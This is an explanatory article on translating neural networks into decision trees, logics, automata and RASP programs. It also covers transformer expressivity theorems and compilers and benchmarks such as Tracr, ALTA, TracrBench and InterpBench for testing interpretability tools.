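# Explaining neural networks by translating them into programs, automata, algorithms and physical models

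## How translating a network differs from simplifying it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights step by step until the function gives good outputs on a large set of examples. Language models, image classifiers and some industrial controllers are neural networks. Anyone who has the file of weights can compute the network's output for any input and inspect every intermediate number. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that knowing all the parts does not amount to understanding the whole.

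Interpretability is the field that tries to close this gap. Many of its methods simplify the network, replacing it with a smaller or cruder description that agrees with it approximately, or only on some inputs. Translation aims to restate the network's computation in another formalism without losing anything. A formalism is a language with exact rules for stating computations, such as a programming language or a set of equations from physics. People have spent decades learning to read and check programs, and researchers hope some of that skill will carry over to a network rewritten as one. If it does, engineers could look for dangerous behaviour in the text of the program as well as in tests.

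### What a network computes

A network consists of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Each layer is made up of neurons. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the results together with a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through a fixed activation function. The most common choice in theoretical work is ReLU(z) = max{0, z}, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−7) = 0. The neurons' outputs are called activations. They depend on the input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

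A ReLU neuron is either on, and outputs the weighted sum of its inputs, or off, and outputs zero. For any fixed set of neurons that are on, the whole network computes a single linear formula. A ReLU network is therefore made up of finitely many linear pieces, each valid in its own region of the input space.

A recurrent network processes a sequence, such as the letters of a word, one symbol at a time, and keeps a list of numbers called its hidden state. At step t it computes the new state from the previous state h(t−1) and the current symbol x(t) as h(t) = f(W·h(t−1) + U·x(t) + b), where the weights W and U and the bias b are the same at every step. After the last symbol, a final layer computes the answer from the final state alone, so whatever the network retains about earlier symbols has to fit into that list of numbers.

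Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, handle sequences differently. Software cuts the text into tokens, words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each position. A transformer has two kinds of layer, and every layer adds its output to the residual stream.

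Attention layers move information between positions, and each contains several attention heads. For every position, a head computes three vectors, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at the positions available to it (in a language model, that position and the earlier ones), turns the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to one, and uses them to take a weighted average of the values. In the sentence "The capital of France is", a head working at "is" might give most of its weight to "France", which would bring information about the country to the position where the model predicts the next word. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer is a small ordinary network that acts on the vector at each position separately, so it moves no information between positions.

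Most transformers apply layer normalization before each of these layers. It shifts and rescales the vector so that its entries have a standard average and spread, then applies a learned scale and usually a learned offset. At the end, one more matrix converts the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores are converted into probabilities for the next token.

### Approximation and isomorphism

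The philosophical distinction behind translation comes from *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020), which argues that neural networks are already explainable. Its example is a medical system that uses an 18-layer network to grade the density of breast tissue in mammograms. To explain why the system put an image in a certain category, one can give the full list of weights, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule that selects the most probable category. The result follows from these by deduction. The paper argues that this is a real explanation and would remain one if more complexity were added. However, it doesn't give most people understanding, which depends partly on the person.

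On this account, interpreting means turning an explanation that someone finds hard to understand into one that is easier. One way to do this is to simplify. If the network computes f, the interpreter can approximate it with a simpler function g whose outputs stay close to those of f, for example by keeping the average squared difference small. The interpreter can also restrict the range of inputs. For positive inputs, a network that computes the absolute value of x just computes x. Translation instead aims for isomorphism, where the new explanation has the same structure as the old one and differs only in being more familiar.

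Erasmus and colleagues remark that "understanding is not isomorphism invariant". A person may understand a sentence in English but not its exact equivalent in another language. So a proof that a program and a network are equivalent does not show that anyone will understand the program. But translation can help only because understanding varies between equivalent forms. If equivalent statements were always equally easy to understand, a person who could not understand a network's weights could not understand any exact restatement of them.

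Interpretability also varies between readers. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) say in *Foundations of Interpretable Models* that any function is interpretable in principle, given a translation and a user who can reason from it to the same results as the function. On this view, it is easy to claim that a function is interpretable, and the whole difficulty is finding a form that real people can reason in.

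### When the tree gets too big

Decision trees illustrate the limits of simplification. A decision tree is a branching series of questions that ends in an answer, and many people find small ones easy to follow. To distil a network into a tree, researchers generate inputs, record the network's outputs, and train the tree on these pairs. Trees can approximate any continuous function, so in principle the tree can match the network as closely as the researcher wants.

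A small decision tree is readable but gets some cases wrong. The tree grows as its accuracy rises, and Erasmus and colleagues report that distilling useful networks tends to produce very large trees. As the tree grows, we lose whatever understanding came from leaving things out. Eventually it does nearly the same job as the network, and the only advantage it could still have is being a tree. By then, interpretation by approximation has become interpretation by isomorphism.

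A network can also be converted exactly, and *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for doing so. For a ReLU network, each level of the tree tests whether one particular neuron is on or off, and each leaf holds the linear formula that applies for that combination of results. A network with hidden layers of two and three neurons needs five tests, which allow up to 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Fifty hidden neurons allow up to 2⁵⁰, about a million billion. Each test is also harder to understand than one in a textbook tree, because it uses a weighted sum of many input features. Monke and colleagues concede that the trees are "possibly too complex to understand", and they use the tree to compute how much each input feature contributed to an output. They simplify only after translating, with the advantage that the summary comes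 from an exact copy of the network.

The explosion is less severe in some settings, because many on-off combinations never occur. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) proves that, for a fixed depth and fixed numbers of inputs and outputs, the size of an exact tree grows only polynomially with the width of the layers. This is useful for a controller with few sensors. But a tree with a million branches is still hard to read, and changing a network's form helps only if the new form suits the computation.

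### A network that picks the larger number

A very small network shows what a well-suited form can do. It takes two numbers, a and b, and computes

ReLU(a − b) + b.

A network with one hidden layer can't carry b directly to the output, so two extra neurons compute ReLU(b) and ReLU(−b), whose difference is b. The last layer combines the outputs of the three hidden neurons with weights 1, 1 and −1.

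| a | b | ReLU(a − b) | ReLU(b) | ReLU(−b) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| 2 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 2 | −5 | 7 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

The output is always the larger of a and b. The proof has two cases. If a is at least b, the first term is a − b, and adding b gives a. If a is less than b, the first term is zero, so the output is b.

"The larger of a and b" and "ReLU(a − b) + b" describe the same function, and neither is an approximation of the other. But a reader of the words can see immediately what a reader of the formula has to work out. The output is always one of the two inputs, raising either input never lowers the output, and swapping a and b makes no difference, even though the formula treats them differently. A reader of the words can also see how to extend the function to a third number.

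The difference also matters for software that checks networks. Safety engineers often want a guaranteed upper limit on a network's output without trying every input. One standard technique, the triangle relaxation, replaces each ReLU with a triangle drawn around its graph. For the network ReLU(a − b) + b, with a and b between 0 and 1, a − b lies between −1 and 1, so the top edge of the triangle is the line (a − b + 1)/2. Adding b gives an upper limit of (a + b + 1)/2, which reaches 3/2 when both inputs are 1. The true maximum is 1, which is obvious once the network is translated as "the larger of a and b". *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) proves that no finite ReLU network, whatever its weights, lets the technique capture the maximum function exactly.

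### Same outputs, different steps

However, the phrase "the larger of a and b" doesn't describe how the network computes its output. A mirror-image network that computes ReLU(b − a) + a gives the same output as the original on every input. For a = 7 and b = 4, the difference neuron ReLU(a − b) in the original network has the value 3, while its counterpart ReLU(b − a) in the mirror image has the value 0. Forcing both neurons to zero changes the original network's output to 4 but leaves the mirror image's output at 7. Someone who knew only that both networks return the larger number could not have predicted this difference.

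Faithfulness, the extent to which an explanation matches the network, therefore has a weaker and a stronger form. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and mechanistically faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's own. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the stronger form explanatory faithfulness and define it as the degree to which the explanation's intermediate values match the network's activations, layer by layer, on a given range of data. "The larger of a and b" is behaviourally faithful to both networks. "Start with b, and add however much a exceeds it" is also mechanistically faithful to the original network, but not to its mirror image.

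Larger networks leave more room for such differences. *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks* (Wang and Basu, 2026) constructs networks that return the largest of up to eight numbers, and *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (2026) does the same for up to twelve. Both papers build their networks from blocks that compare two sums, each adding up the maxima of pairs of inputs. For eight numbers, Wang and Basu use sums of four such maxima, and the other paper uses sums of three. Both networks are exactly right on every input, so nobody could tell them apart by their outputs.

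It is hard to establish that a behavioural match holds on every input. If it did hold, someone who only wants to know what the network will do might have no reason to care about the steps.

### Checking a translation, and reading a long one

*Neural Interpretable Reasoning* (Barbiero, Marra and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal test of a translation using a thermostat whose owner has lost the manual. He sets the wheel to 6, the display shows 1, and he is too hot. In his own terms, a wheel at 6 means high heat, and high heat means discomfort, so his reasoning matches the machine's result. A translation passes the test if, for every setting, translating first and then working out the answer gives the same result as working out the answer first and then translating it.

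A full check of n yes-or-no variables must try 2ⁿ settings. A black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, about 10³⁰. In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) therefore call the full check intractable. They also hold that interpretability requires being able to predict a model's outputs, but that this is not enough.

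Mathematical proof can sometimes replace the enumeration, as the two cases did for a and b. The network for twelve numbers has such a proof. Reordering the inputs does not change their maximum, so the proof only needs to cover inputs in increasing order. For these, the problem becomes a finite set of linear equations that a computer can solve in exact fractions. Networks that have learned from data rarely have such a symmetry, so researchers mostly have to sample inputs or change something inside the network, and then argue about how much the results prove.

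Philosophers disagree about whether a long translation helps anyone. Erasmus and colleagues hold that a complicated explanation is still an explanation, even if people may not understand it. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, argues that an explanation must be true to the facts and that people must be able to grasp it, and that these demands conflict. Citing the complete history of an output, including the model, its training and all its data, would be true but far too large to grasp, so Räz does not count it as an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi tie understanding to compression, though they admit that compressing a file does not generally make it easier to understand.

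The maximum networks are unusually well suited to translation. Wang and Basu solved a system of 21,953 equations in 193,623 unknowns to find their network for eight numbers, and it translates into "the largest of the eight". A language model may not contain anything so brief. A faithful translation of one may run to millions of lines, and a critic could fairly object that a perfect explanation only restates the model. But programmers routinely work with software too large for any one person to hold in mind. They search it, run parts of it separately and prove things about the pieces. Whether they could do the same with a translated network depends a good deal on the language it is translated into.

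## Choosing the formalism to translate into

Researchers have translated networks into programs, logical formulas, finite automata, named algorithms and models from physics. The choice among these depends on whether the translation is exact, how fast its size grows with the network's, whether a reader can interpret its variables, what tools exist for analysing it, and which inputs it covers. A formalism rarely does well on all five criteria. Binary search, for instance, is short and well understood, but a network that performs it on one kind of input may do something else on other inputs.

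The table roughly compares the formalisms. A finite automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads a string symbol by symbol and changes state by fixed rules. A spin model, which physicists first used for magnets, consists of many two-valued units that influence one another.

| Formalism | Its variables | What people can already do with it | Common weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | Quantities that each line computes | Read, run, search and debug them | May be as long as the network |
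| Logic | Statements about the input | Prove what follows from them | Formulas may describe arbitrary numbers |
| Finite automata | The current state | Check whether two are equivalent | Cannot count without limit |
| Named algorithms | The algorithm's intermediate results | Apply everything known about the algorithm | Someone has to guess the algorithm first |
| Spin models | Two-valued units and their interactions | Calculate average behaviour and sudden transitions | Less informative about single inputs |

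Existing tools can be a strong reason to pick a formalism. Temporal logic is a language for statements about what happens before or after a given moment, and engineers already use it to verify systems. *Counting Like Transformers* (Yang and Chiang, 2024) gives the example "At no point will the temperature go below zero." If a network had a short translation into temporal logic, engineers could try the same verification methods on it.

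### Why exactness is cheap

Of the five criteria, exactness can always be met for ReLU networks, since they all have exact decision trees. Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, concluded from this equivalence that neural networks are "interpretable by design". *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) gives a formal proof for ReLU networks without recurrence, and adds that finding and storing all the linear pieces is a challenge. Aytekin's conclusion is too strong, because the equivalence also holds for networks with random weights, so the existence of a tree doesn't show that anyone could understand a particular network.

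For one layer of 20 ReLU units with two inputs, a naive tree that tests every unit has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 leaves, but inputs can reach at most 211 of them. The two inputs are coordinates on a plane, and each unit switches between on and off along a straight line. The first line cuts the plane into two regions. Each new line crosses every earlier line at most once, so the second line adds at most two regions, the third at most three, and so on. Twenty lines therefore make at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 211 regions, each matching one leaf. *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013) derives the general formula by adding one line at a time.

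A list of linear regions is thus a much better exact translation than the naive tree, but it is still longer than the network. Each region needs a linear formula with three numbers, so the formulas alone take up to 633 numbers, and describing where the regions are takes more. The network, with one output, has 81 weights and biases.

Depth can make the list far longer, because later layers reuse the work of earlier ones. For example, as x goes from 0 to 2, ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so inputs of 0.3 and 1.7 both give 0.3. If a unit in the next layer switches on at 0.3, it creates a boundary at both inputs. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) describes this as folding the input space. By stacking folds, it proves that for a network with two inputs, some choice of weights gives two layers of ten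 units at least 1,400 regions, while one layer of 20 units can produce at most 211. Four layers of ten can produce at least 875,000 regions, compared with at most 821 for one layer of 40.

Trained networks don't seem to come close to these figures. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) estimate that the number of regions in a typical network with two inputs is about half the square of its number of neurons, whatever its depth. For 20 neurons, that is 200 regions. They also trained networks on images of handwritten digits and counted the regions on planes through the space of images. The counts started near the estimate and changed little during training. Training on random data didn't raise them much either.

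But a whole image has hundreds of inputs or more, and Hanin and Rolnick's limit grows quickly with the number of inputs. Once there are at least as many inputs as neurons, the limit is 2 to the power of the number of neurons. With 20 inputs, our layer of 20 units can reach all 1,048,576 combinations, and the naive tree no longer has any empty leaves. It is also hard to work out the length of the list in advance. In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) proved that counting the regions is NP-hard even with one hidden layer. Roughly, this means that a fast general method would also solve a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. With two or more hidden layers, even approximate counting is hard.

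Monke and colleagues also used their exact trees to check popular methods for estimating how much each input feature matters, and found that these methods failed to reproduce explanations already known to be correct. But the trees are exact only for piecewise linear activations. Smooth activations have to be approximated with many short straight pieces, which multiplies the branches. Softmax, which transformers use to turn attention scores into weights, isn't piecewise linear either.

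### What transformers can express

Much of the theory of transformers uses logic instead. Theorists treat the transformer as a recognizer, which reads a string and accepts or rejects it. The set of strings it accepts is called its language. An expressivity theorem states which languages a given type of transformer can recognize. All of these theorems idealize the transformer, and the results depend heavily on the idealizations chosen.

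One idealization is hard attention, where each head attends only to the highest-scoring position. Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023), in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, also assume that a position sees only the positions to one side of it, excluding itself, and has no other information about its place in the string. A star-free language is a set of strings definable from single symbols using "or", "not" and "followed by", with no instruction to repeat. The strings ab, abab, ababab and so on form a star-free language, because they are exactly the nonempty strings of a's and b's that don't start with b, don't end with a, and never contain aa or bb. The strings of a's with even length don't form one, because checking them requires keeping track of odd and even.

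Small changes to the assumptions change which languages a transformer can recognize. If the attention layers always let a position attend to itself, as standard transformers do, the model can no longer recognize the ab language. If positions carry a suitable periodic signal, it can recognize the even-length language, because the signal at the last position shows whether that position's number is even. In either case, it still cannot compute parity, which is whether a string contains an odd number of b's.

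Real transformers use soft attention, which spreads weight over many positions. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025) keeps soft attention but assumes fixed precision, meaning that every value is stored in the same limited number of bits however long the input is. A head that spreads its weight over too many positions therefore gives each one so little that the weight rounds to zero. As in the hard-attention theorem, there are no positional encodings and positions can't attend to themselves. Li and Cotterell prove that these transformers have the same expressive power as a fragment of temporal logic whose only temporal operator is "at some earlier position".

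This class includes "the string contains an a" and "an a, later a b, later a c", but not the ab language. Every language in the class has an automaton that never returns to a state it has left, whereas checking abab means switching back and forth between a state where the next letter must be a and one where it must be b.

Neither of these classes can compare two counts of unlimited size. C-RASP can. It is a variant of RASP, a small programming language whose operations mirror the parts of a transformer, and Yang and Chiang built it around counting. A C-RASP program can test which symbol stands at a position, count the positions so far that meet a condition, add and compare counts, and combine the results with "and" and "not". To recognize balanced brackets, it counts opening and closing brackets up to each position and marks a violation wherever the closing ones are ahead. It accepts if the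 final counts are equal and there were no violations. On the string)( the program computes:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ( |
| Opening brackets so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Closing brackets so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Violation here | no | no | yes | no |
| Violations so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The final counts match, but the violation at position 3 means that the program rejects the string.

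Every C-RASP program compiles into a soft-attention transformer that works on inputs of any length, assuming unlimited numerical precision. The transformer needs this precision because attention takes averages, so it stores each count at position i divided by i + 1, and these fractions become finer as the string grows. Conversely, every fixed-precision transformer of this kind translates into C-RASP. Yang and Chiang suspect that C-RASP can't handle two types of bracket at once, or even check whether a string contains aa, which is easy with hard attention.

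Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, let the precision grow with the logarithm of the input length while the weights stay fixed. They prove that every such transformer has an equivalent sentence in first-order logic with majority quantifiers. Ordinary first-order logic has "some position" and "every position", and a majority quantifier, M, adds "at least half of all positions". According to *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025), ordinary first-order logic is enough for hard attention but not for soft attention. With M, one can define the strings that consist of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's:

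M*i*. a(*i*) ∧ M*j*. b(*j*) ∧ ¬∃*k*,*ℓ*. (a(*k*) ∧ b(*ℓ*) ∧ *ℓ* < *k*)

In words, at least half the symbols are a, at least half are b, and no b comes before an a. The string aaabbbbb fails the first condition, and baaaabbb fails the third. The theorem holds in only one direction, and Merrill and Sabharwal believe that many sentences of this logic correspond to no transformer.

Their theorem also implies that, for any input, the transformer's answer equals one binary digit of the quotient of two whole numbers. This restatement is exact and very short, but all the difficulty is now in the formulas that produce the two numbers.

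### What a trained transformer does

These theorems describe what some choice of weights could compute, but training may never reach those weights. Yang and colleagues give parity as an example. Researchers have worked out weights by hand that let soft-attention transformers compute it, but transformers don't learn it in practice.

A proof that no transformer of some type can recognize a language does apply to trained transformers that fit the idealization. *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (2023) translated fixed-precision transformers into an earlier logic with counting. That logic can't define the set of strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, yet trained transformers have learned a harder version with three letters. Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the mismatch to input length. Ordinary 16-bit numbers are precise enough to spread attention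 evenly over about 100 million tokens, so the theoretical limit only matters for inputs longer than those used in practice.

Li and Cotterell tested their theorem by training transformers on strings of up to 40 symbols and evaluating them on strings of 41 to 500. They ran each experiment 15 times using different random seeds and learning rates. For all five languages inside the class, at least one run got every test string right. The best run on parity, which lies outside the class, scored 52.1%, about as good as guessing. The best run on brackets that never nest, which is the ab language in other symbols, scored 87.7%. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, reached 100% on every language in at least one run, so the training data were sufficient.

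Theory and experiment match closely here, but rounding can't explain the match, because the networks used 32-bit numbers and their attention could cover every position in the test strings without any weight rounding to zero. Training probably helped keep the networks inside the class.

Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem is also restricted to a single pass through the network. Their proof no longer works if the model can write tokens and read them back, as current language models do when they reason through a problem in text.

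### Formulas that mean nothing to a reader

A logic translation can be exact for every input and still have variables that nobody can interpret. The proofs generally describe the individual numbers that the transformer stores. With fixed precision, each number has finitely many possible values, so a formula can state when a given dimension of the residual stream takes a given value. The result is roughly one formula, or a small set of formulas, for each dimension at each layer. A formula might give the exact condition under which dimension 2,017 exceeds 0.5 after layer 9. That may not help a reader understand the model, because training doesn't require a single dimension to represent something people have a word for.

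Merrill and Sabharwal are more hopeful. They speculate that the translated model could be easier to interpret, because each part of a logical sentence is a constraint on the input, while a transformer's own modules map between "arbitrary latent spaces". That would help if the constraints were as simple as "at least half the symbols are a", but the condition on dimension 2,017 is also a constraint on the input, and writing it out could take millions of symbols.

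Exact translation into a programming language has a similar problem with size. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) give an exact translation for transformers whose layer normalization behaves linearly, but the resulting program is exponentially larger than the transformer. They also note that the expressivity theorems do not establish whether trained models compute in a way people can interpret.

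Some evidence suggests that trained transformers have meaningful variables that don't line up with single dimensions. Li and Cotterell trained transformers to predict the next symbol in strings from three automata, then trained a linear classifier to identify each automaton's current state from the activations. The states separated cleanly for two languages inside their class but overlapped for a third outside it, even though the best run on that third language predicted 98.3% of symbols correctly.

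We can be certain what a dimension means when a person has assigned its meaning. Yang and Chiang compile logical formulas into transformers in which each truth value has its own pair of dimensions, so anyone with the formula can look up what each pair stands for.

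## Writing known programs into transformer weights

Researchers can also translate in the opposite direction, from a program to a network. A compiled transformer gets its weights from a program instead of from training. Because the program is known, researchers mainly use these networks to check interpretability tools, by comparing what a tool finds in the weights with what the compiler put there.

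### The operations of RASP

Most of these compilers start from RASP, which Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) introduced in *Thinking Like Transformers*. A RASP program works on whole sequences at once. It starts with the sequence of input symbols and the sequence of their positions, and uses a few operations to build new sequences of the same length.

| RASP operation | What it does | Matching part of a transformer |
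|---|---|---|
| `tokens`, `indices` | Give the input symbols and their positions | Starting values of the residual stream |
| Elementwise operations | Apply one rule at every position separately | MLP layer |
| `select` | Marks which positions each position reads from | Attention weights |
| `aggregate` | Averages the values at the marked positions | Weighted average of the values |
| `selector_width` | Counts the marked positions | Attention followed by an MLP layer |

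Elementwise operations can be almost any function, since a large enough MLP can approximate them. Select is more restricted because it takes two positions at a time and uses only one value from each to determine whether the first should read from the second. When a position reads from only one position, aggregate's average is the value there, so select and aggregate together can copy. To reverse a string, each position selects its mirror image and copies the symbol there.

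Counting is harder, because attention weights always sum to one. If every marked position holds a 1, the average is 1 whether there are two of them or two hundred. Selector width gets around this with an extra token, written §, at the start of the input. The program that counts how often each letter occurs shows how:

```
same = select(tokens, tokens, ==)
histogram = selector_width(same)
```

The first line makes each letter select every copy of itself. In the second, the attention head also attends to §, which holds the value 1 while all the letters hold 0. If a letter has w copies, the head spreads its attention over w + 1 positions and returns 1/(w + 1). An MLP layer then takes the reciprocal and subtracts 1. On "hello" this gives:

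| Letter | h | e | l | l | o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies selected | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Output of the head | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Output of the MLP | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

A RASP program also predicts how large a transformer the task needs. Each aggregate operation needs an attention head in a later layer than anything it depends on. The histogram needs one layer with one head, or two heads if there is no § to count against. Reversing a string needs two layers, because the string's length has to be computed before each position can be matched with its mirror image.

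Weiss and colleagues trained transformers of the predicted sizes on eight tasks. The best networks scored 96% on one task and above 99.5% on the others. When they removed a layer from the network for reversing strings, its average accuracy fell from 99.9% to 23.1%. The sorting program needs two layers, but networks with one layer still scored 99.0% on sorting. They seem to have learned a different method, in which a single head counts how often each symbol occurs and every position uses these counts to determine which symbol belongs there. So a correct RASP program for a task may not be the program a trained network runs.

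### How Tracr builds the weights

Weiss and colleagues worked out the layers and heads but did not set the weights. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presented a compiler that does. Its running example computes, at each position, the fraction of symbols so far that are x. The program marks each x with a 1 and every other symbol with a 0, selects all positions up to the current one, and averages their marks. On the string xacx it returns 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

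Tracr first turns the program into a graph showing which variables depend on which. It then lists every value each variable could take. The list is finite because the user fixes the vocabulary and the maximum input length in advance.

Next, Tracr translates each operation separately, using a library of hand-built blocks. An elementwise operation becomes an MLP, which works as a lookup table from each possible input to its output if the variable takes distinct values, such as letters, or approximates the function piece by piece if the variable is a number.

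A selector becomes the matrix that compares queries with keys. It gives selected pairs a score of 1, other pairs 0, and the start token 1/2. Tracr multiplies these scores by 100 before the softmax, so the selected positions split almost all the attention equally, and the start token gets it only when the program selects nothing. For counting, Tracr raises the start token's score to 1, so it always gets the same share as each selected position. The aggregate operation becomes a second matrix, which reads the values and writes their average.

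Tracr then assigns the blocks to layers, placing each block after those it depends on. The example needs an MLP layer followed by an attention layer. But Tracr's transformers always begin with attention and alternate between the two kinds, so this one has four layers, of which the first and last do nothing.

Each variable has its own subspace of the residual stream throughout the network. A categorical variable takes up one dimension per possible value, with a 1 for the current value and 0 for the others. A numerical variable takes up one dimension. The example has 14 dimensions: 12 for the input, one for the marks and one for the fractions. On the input xacx, the dimension for the marks holds 1, 0, 0, 1 after the second layer, and the dimension for the fractions holds the answer after the third. Finally, Tracr assembles everything into ordinary weight matrices. The resulting transformer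 has no layer normalization.

This makes the networks easy to read but wasteful. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that they often have more layers than they need and a much larger residual stream than usual. The lookup tables also grow quickly, because an operation on two variables needs an entry for every pair of values. Two variables with 100 values each need 10,000 entries.

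Tracr also can't compile everything in RASP. A RASP program can select positions that meet either of two conditions, but a single attention head usually can't. Adding the scores for the two conditions gives 2 where both hold and 1 where only one does. After the multiplication by 100, nearly all the attention goes to the positions that score 2, although "or" should also select those that score 1. Lindner and colleagues prove that, apart from special cases, no other choice of scores does better. The programmer has to rewrite the program, usually with a larger variable that combines the two conditions.

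### ALTA and later compilers

*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) introduces a language and compiler that replace Tracr's large lookup tables with lists of rules that include only the relevant variables. To check whether a six-letter word is in a list of 1,000, a full table needs 26⁶ entries, about 309 million, while ALTA needs 1,000 rules. One ALTA program translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Its variables have more than 10⁶⁰ possible combinations of values, but the compiled MLP has fewer than 2,000 hidden dimensions.

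ALTA also adds loops by giving every layer the same weights and running the network until it has finished, which makes parity possible. In ALTA's parity program, once the position to its left is done, each position copies that position's result and flips it if its own symbol is a 1. On 1, 0, 1 the network produces 1, 1, 0 after two layers, and the final 0 means that the number of ones is even. The theorems that rule out parity apply to networks with a fixed number of layers, but this program uses more layers for longer strings. Another ALTA program adds two whole numbers of any length, and its compiled version got every test sum right with numbers of up to 50 digits.

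Shaw and colleagues then tested whether training produces such programs. They trained transformers on parity with strings of up to 20 symbols and tested them on strings of 21 to 40. The networks were accurate on some longer strings, but not on strings with more ones than any they had been trained on. A different program, which counts the ones in a single layer and looks up whether the count is odd or even, would fail in the same way because it has no entries for larger counts. The counting program needs 31 rules to fit the training data, while the step-by-step program needs 7. The networks behaved like the longer program, which needs fewer layers. Choosing the shortest program that fits a network's behaviour could therefore mean choosing the wrong one.

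Later work has made the compiled networks smaller or put them inside other models. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) modifies ALTA so that a yes-or-no variable takes one dimension instead of two, and two rules are enough to add 1 to a running total of any size or subtract 1 from it. AlgorithmicLM, which the survey *The New Compiler Stack* (2026) describes, combines separately compiled algorithms into one network. Two 2026 compilers by Divyansh Agrawal, QwenPU and Qwenputer, write a vector processor and a computer into the weights of an already trained language model. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) builds on them.

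By late 2026, language models could do the compiling themselves. Researchers at MIT reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could write, in one reply and without tools, all 20,486 weights of a network that plays the video game Breakout. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), and Astra's networks scored 514, 550 and 307 in three runs, compared with 517 in the original. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) also uses no compiler or special language. It starts from explanations, which an agent turns into weights.

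But the resulting networks are still programs. In the MIT group's Breakout network, only 815 weights are nonzero. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) finds that 99% of the parameters are exactly zero in 21 written transformers for language tasks, released by another group, Singh and colleagues. When Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network that recognizes handwritten digits, a task for which nobody has a short program, it averaged 50% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average picture of each digit gives 82%, and training a network of the same shape gives 97%.

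### Testing interpretability tools on known programs

A test bed needs many programs, and RASP is hard to write. In *TracrBench*, Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) collected 121 programs with their compiled transformers. They had GPT-4 attempt each program and wrote the ones it got wrong themselves, checking every program and its compiled network on 1,000 inputs. The best language model of the time solved 57 of the 101 programs kept for testing, although it could solve 96% of the same tasks in Python. Most of the programs use 3 to 10 RASP functions, and the longest uses 43. They tested only how well language models write RASP and did not score interpretability tools.

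The TracrBench paper recommends the benchmark for testing tools but not for developing them, because its weights look very different from those of trained transformers. A tool could do well by exploiting the tidiness of compiled weights. The paper also says that any tool that can interpret a trained transformer should be able to interpret a compiled one. Lindner and colleagues are less sure, since a method might rely on features that only trained networks have. If they are right, a tool that fails on compiled networks could still work on trained ones.

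Lindner and colleagues tried to make the networks more realistic by training a matrix to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions, leaving all the other weights fixed. The network that computes the fraction of x's worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A network that sorts numbers also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the original's, where 1 would be a perfect match. The original stored each number's destination as a 1 in one of several dimensions, while the compressed network seems to store it as a single quantity. The compressed network still behaved like its program, but the program no longer described its steps exactly.

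Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, train transformers from scratch and force each one to follow a given program. Of the 86 models in InterpBench, 85 follow RASP programs, including 59 from TracrBench. The other follows a circuit that researchers had proposed to explain how a language model identifies who receives something in a sentence. A circuit is the set of components and connections in a model that perform a task.

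Training uses interchange interventions, which replace part of a network's internal state with its state from another input. After each replacement, the new transformer has to give the same answer as the compiled one does after the matching replacement. An earlier version of this method replaced only the states of components with a role in the program, so the other components could still influence the output, and they did. The strict version also replaces the states of these other components and penalizes the network if its answer changes. For the 16 main models, training continued until the network passed every such check on held-out data. The distribution of the resulting weights is much closer to that of ordinarily trained weights than Tracr's is.

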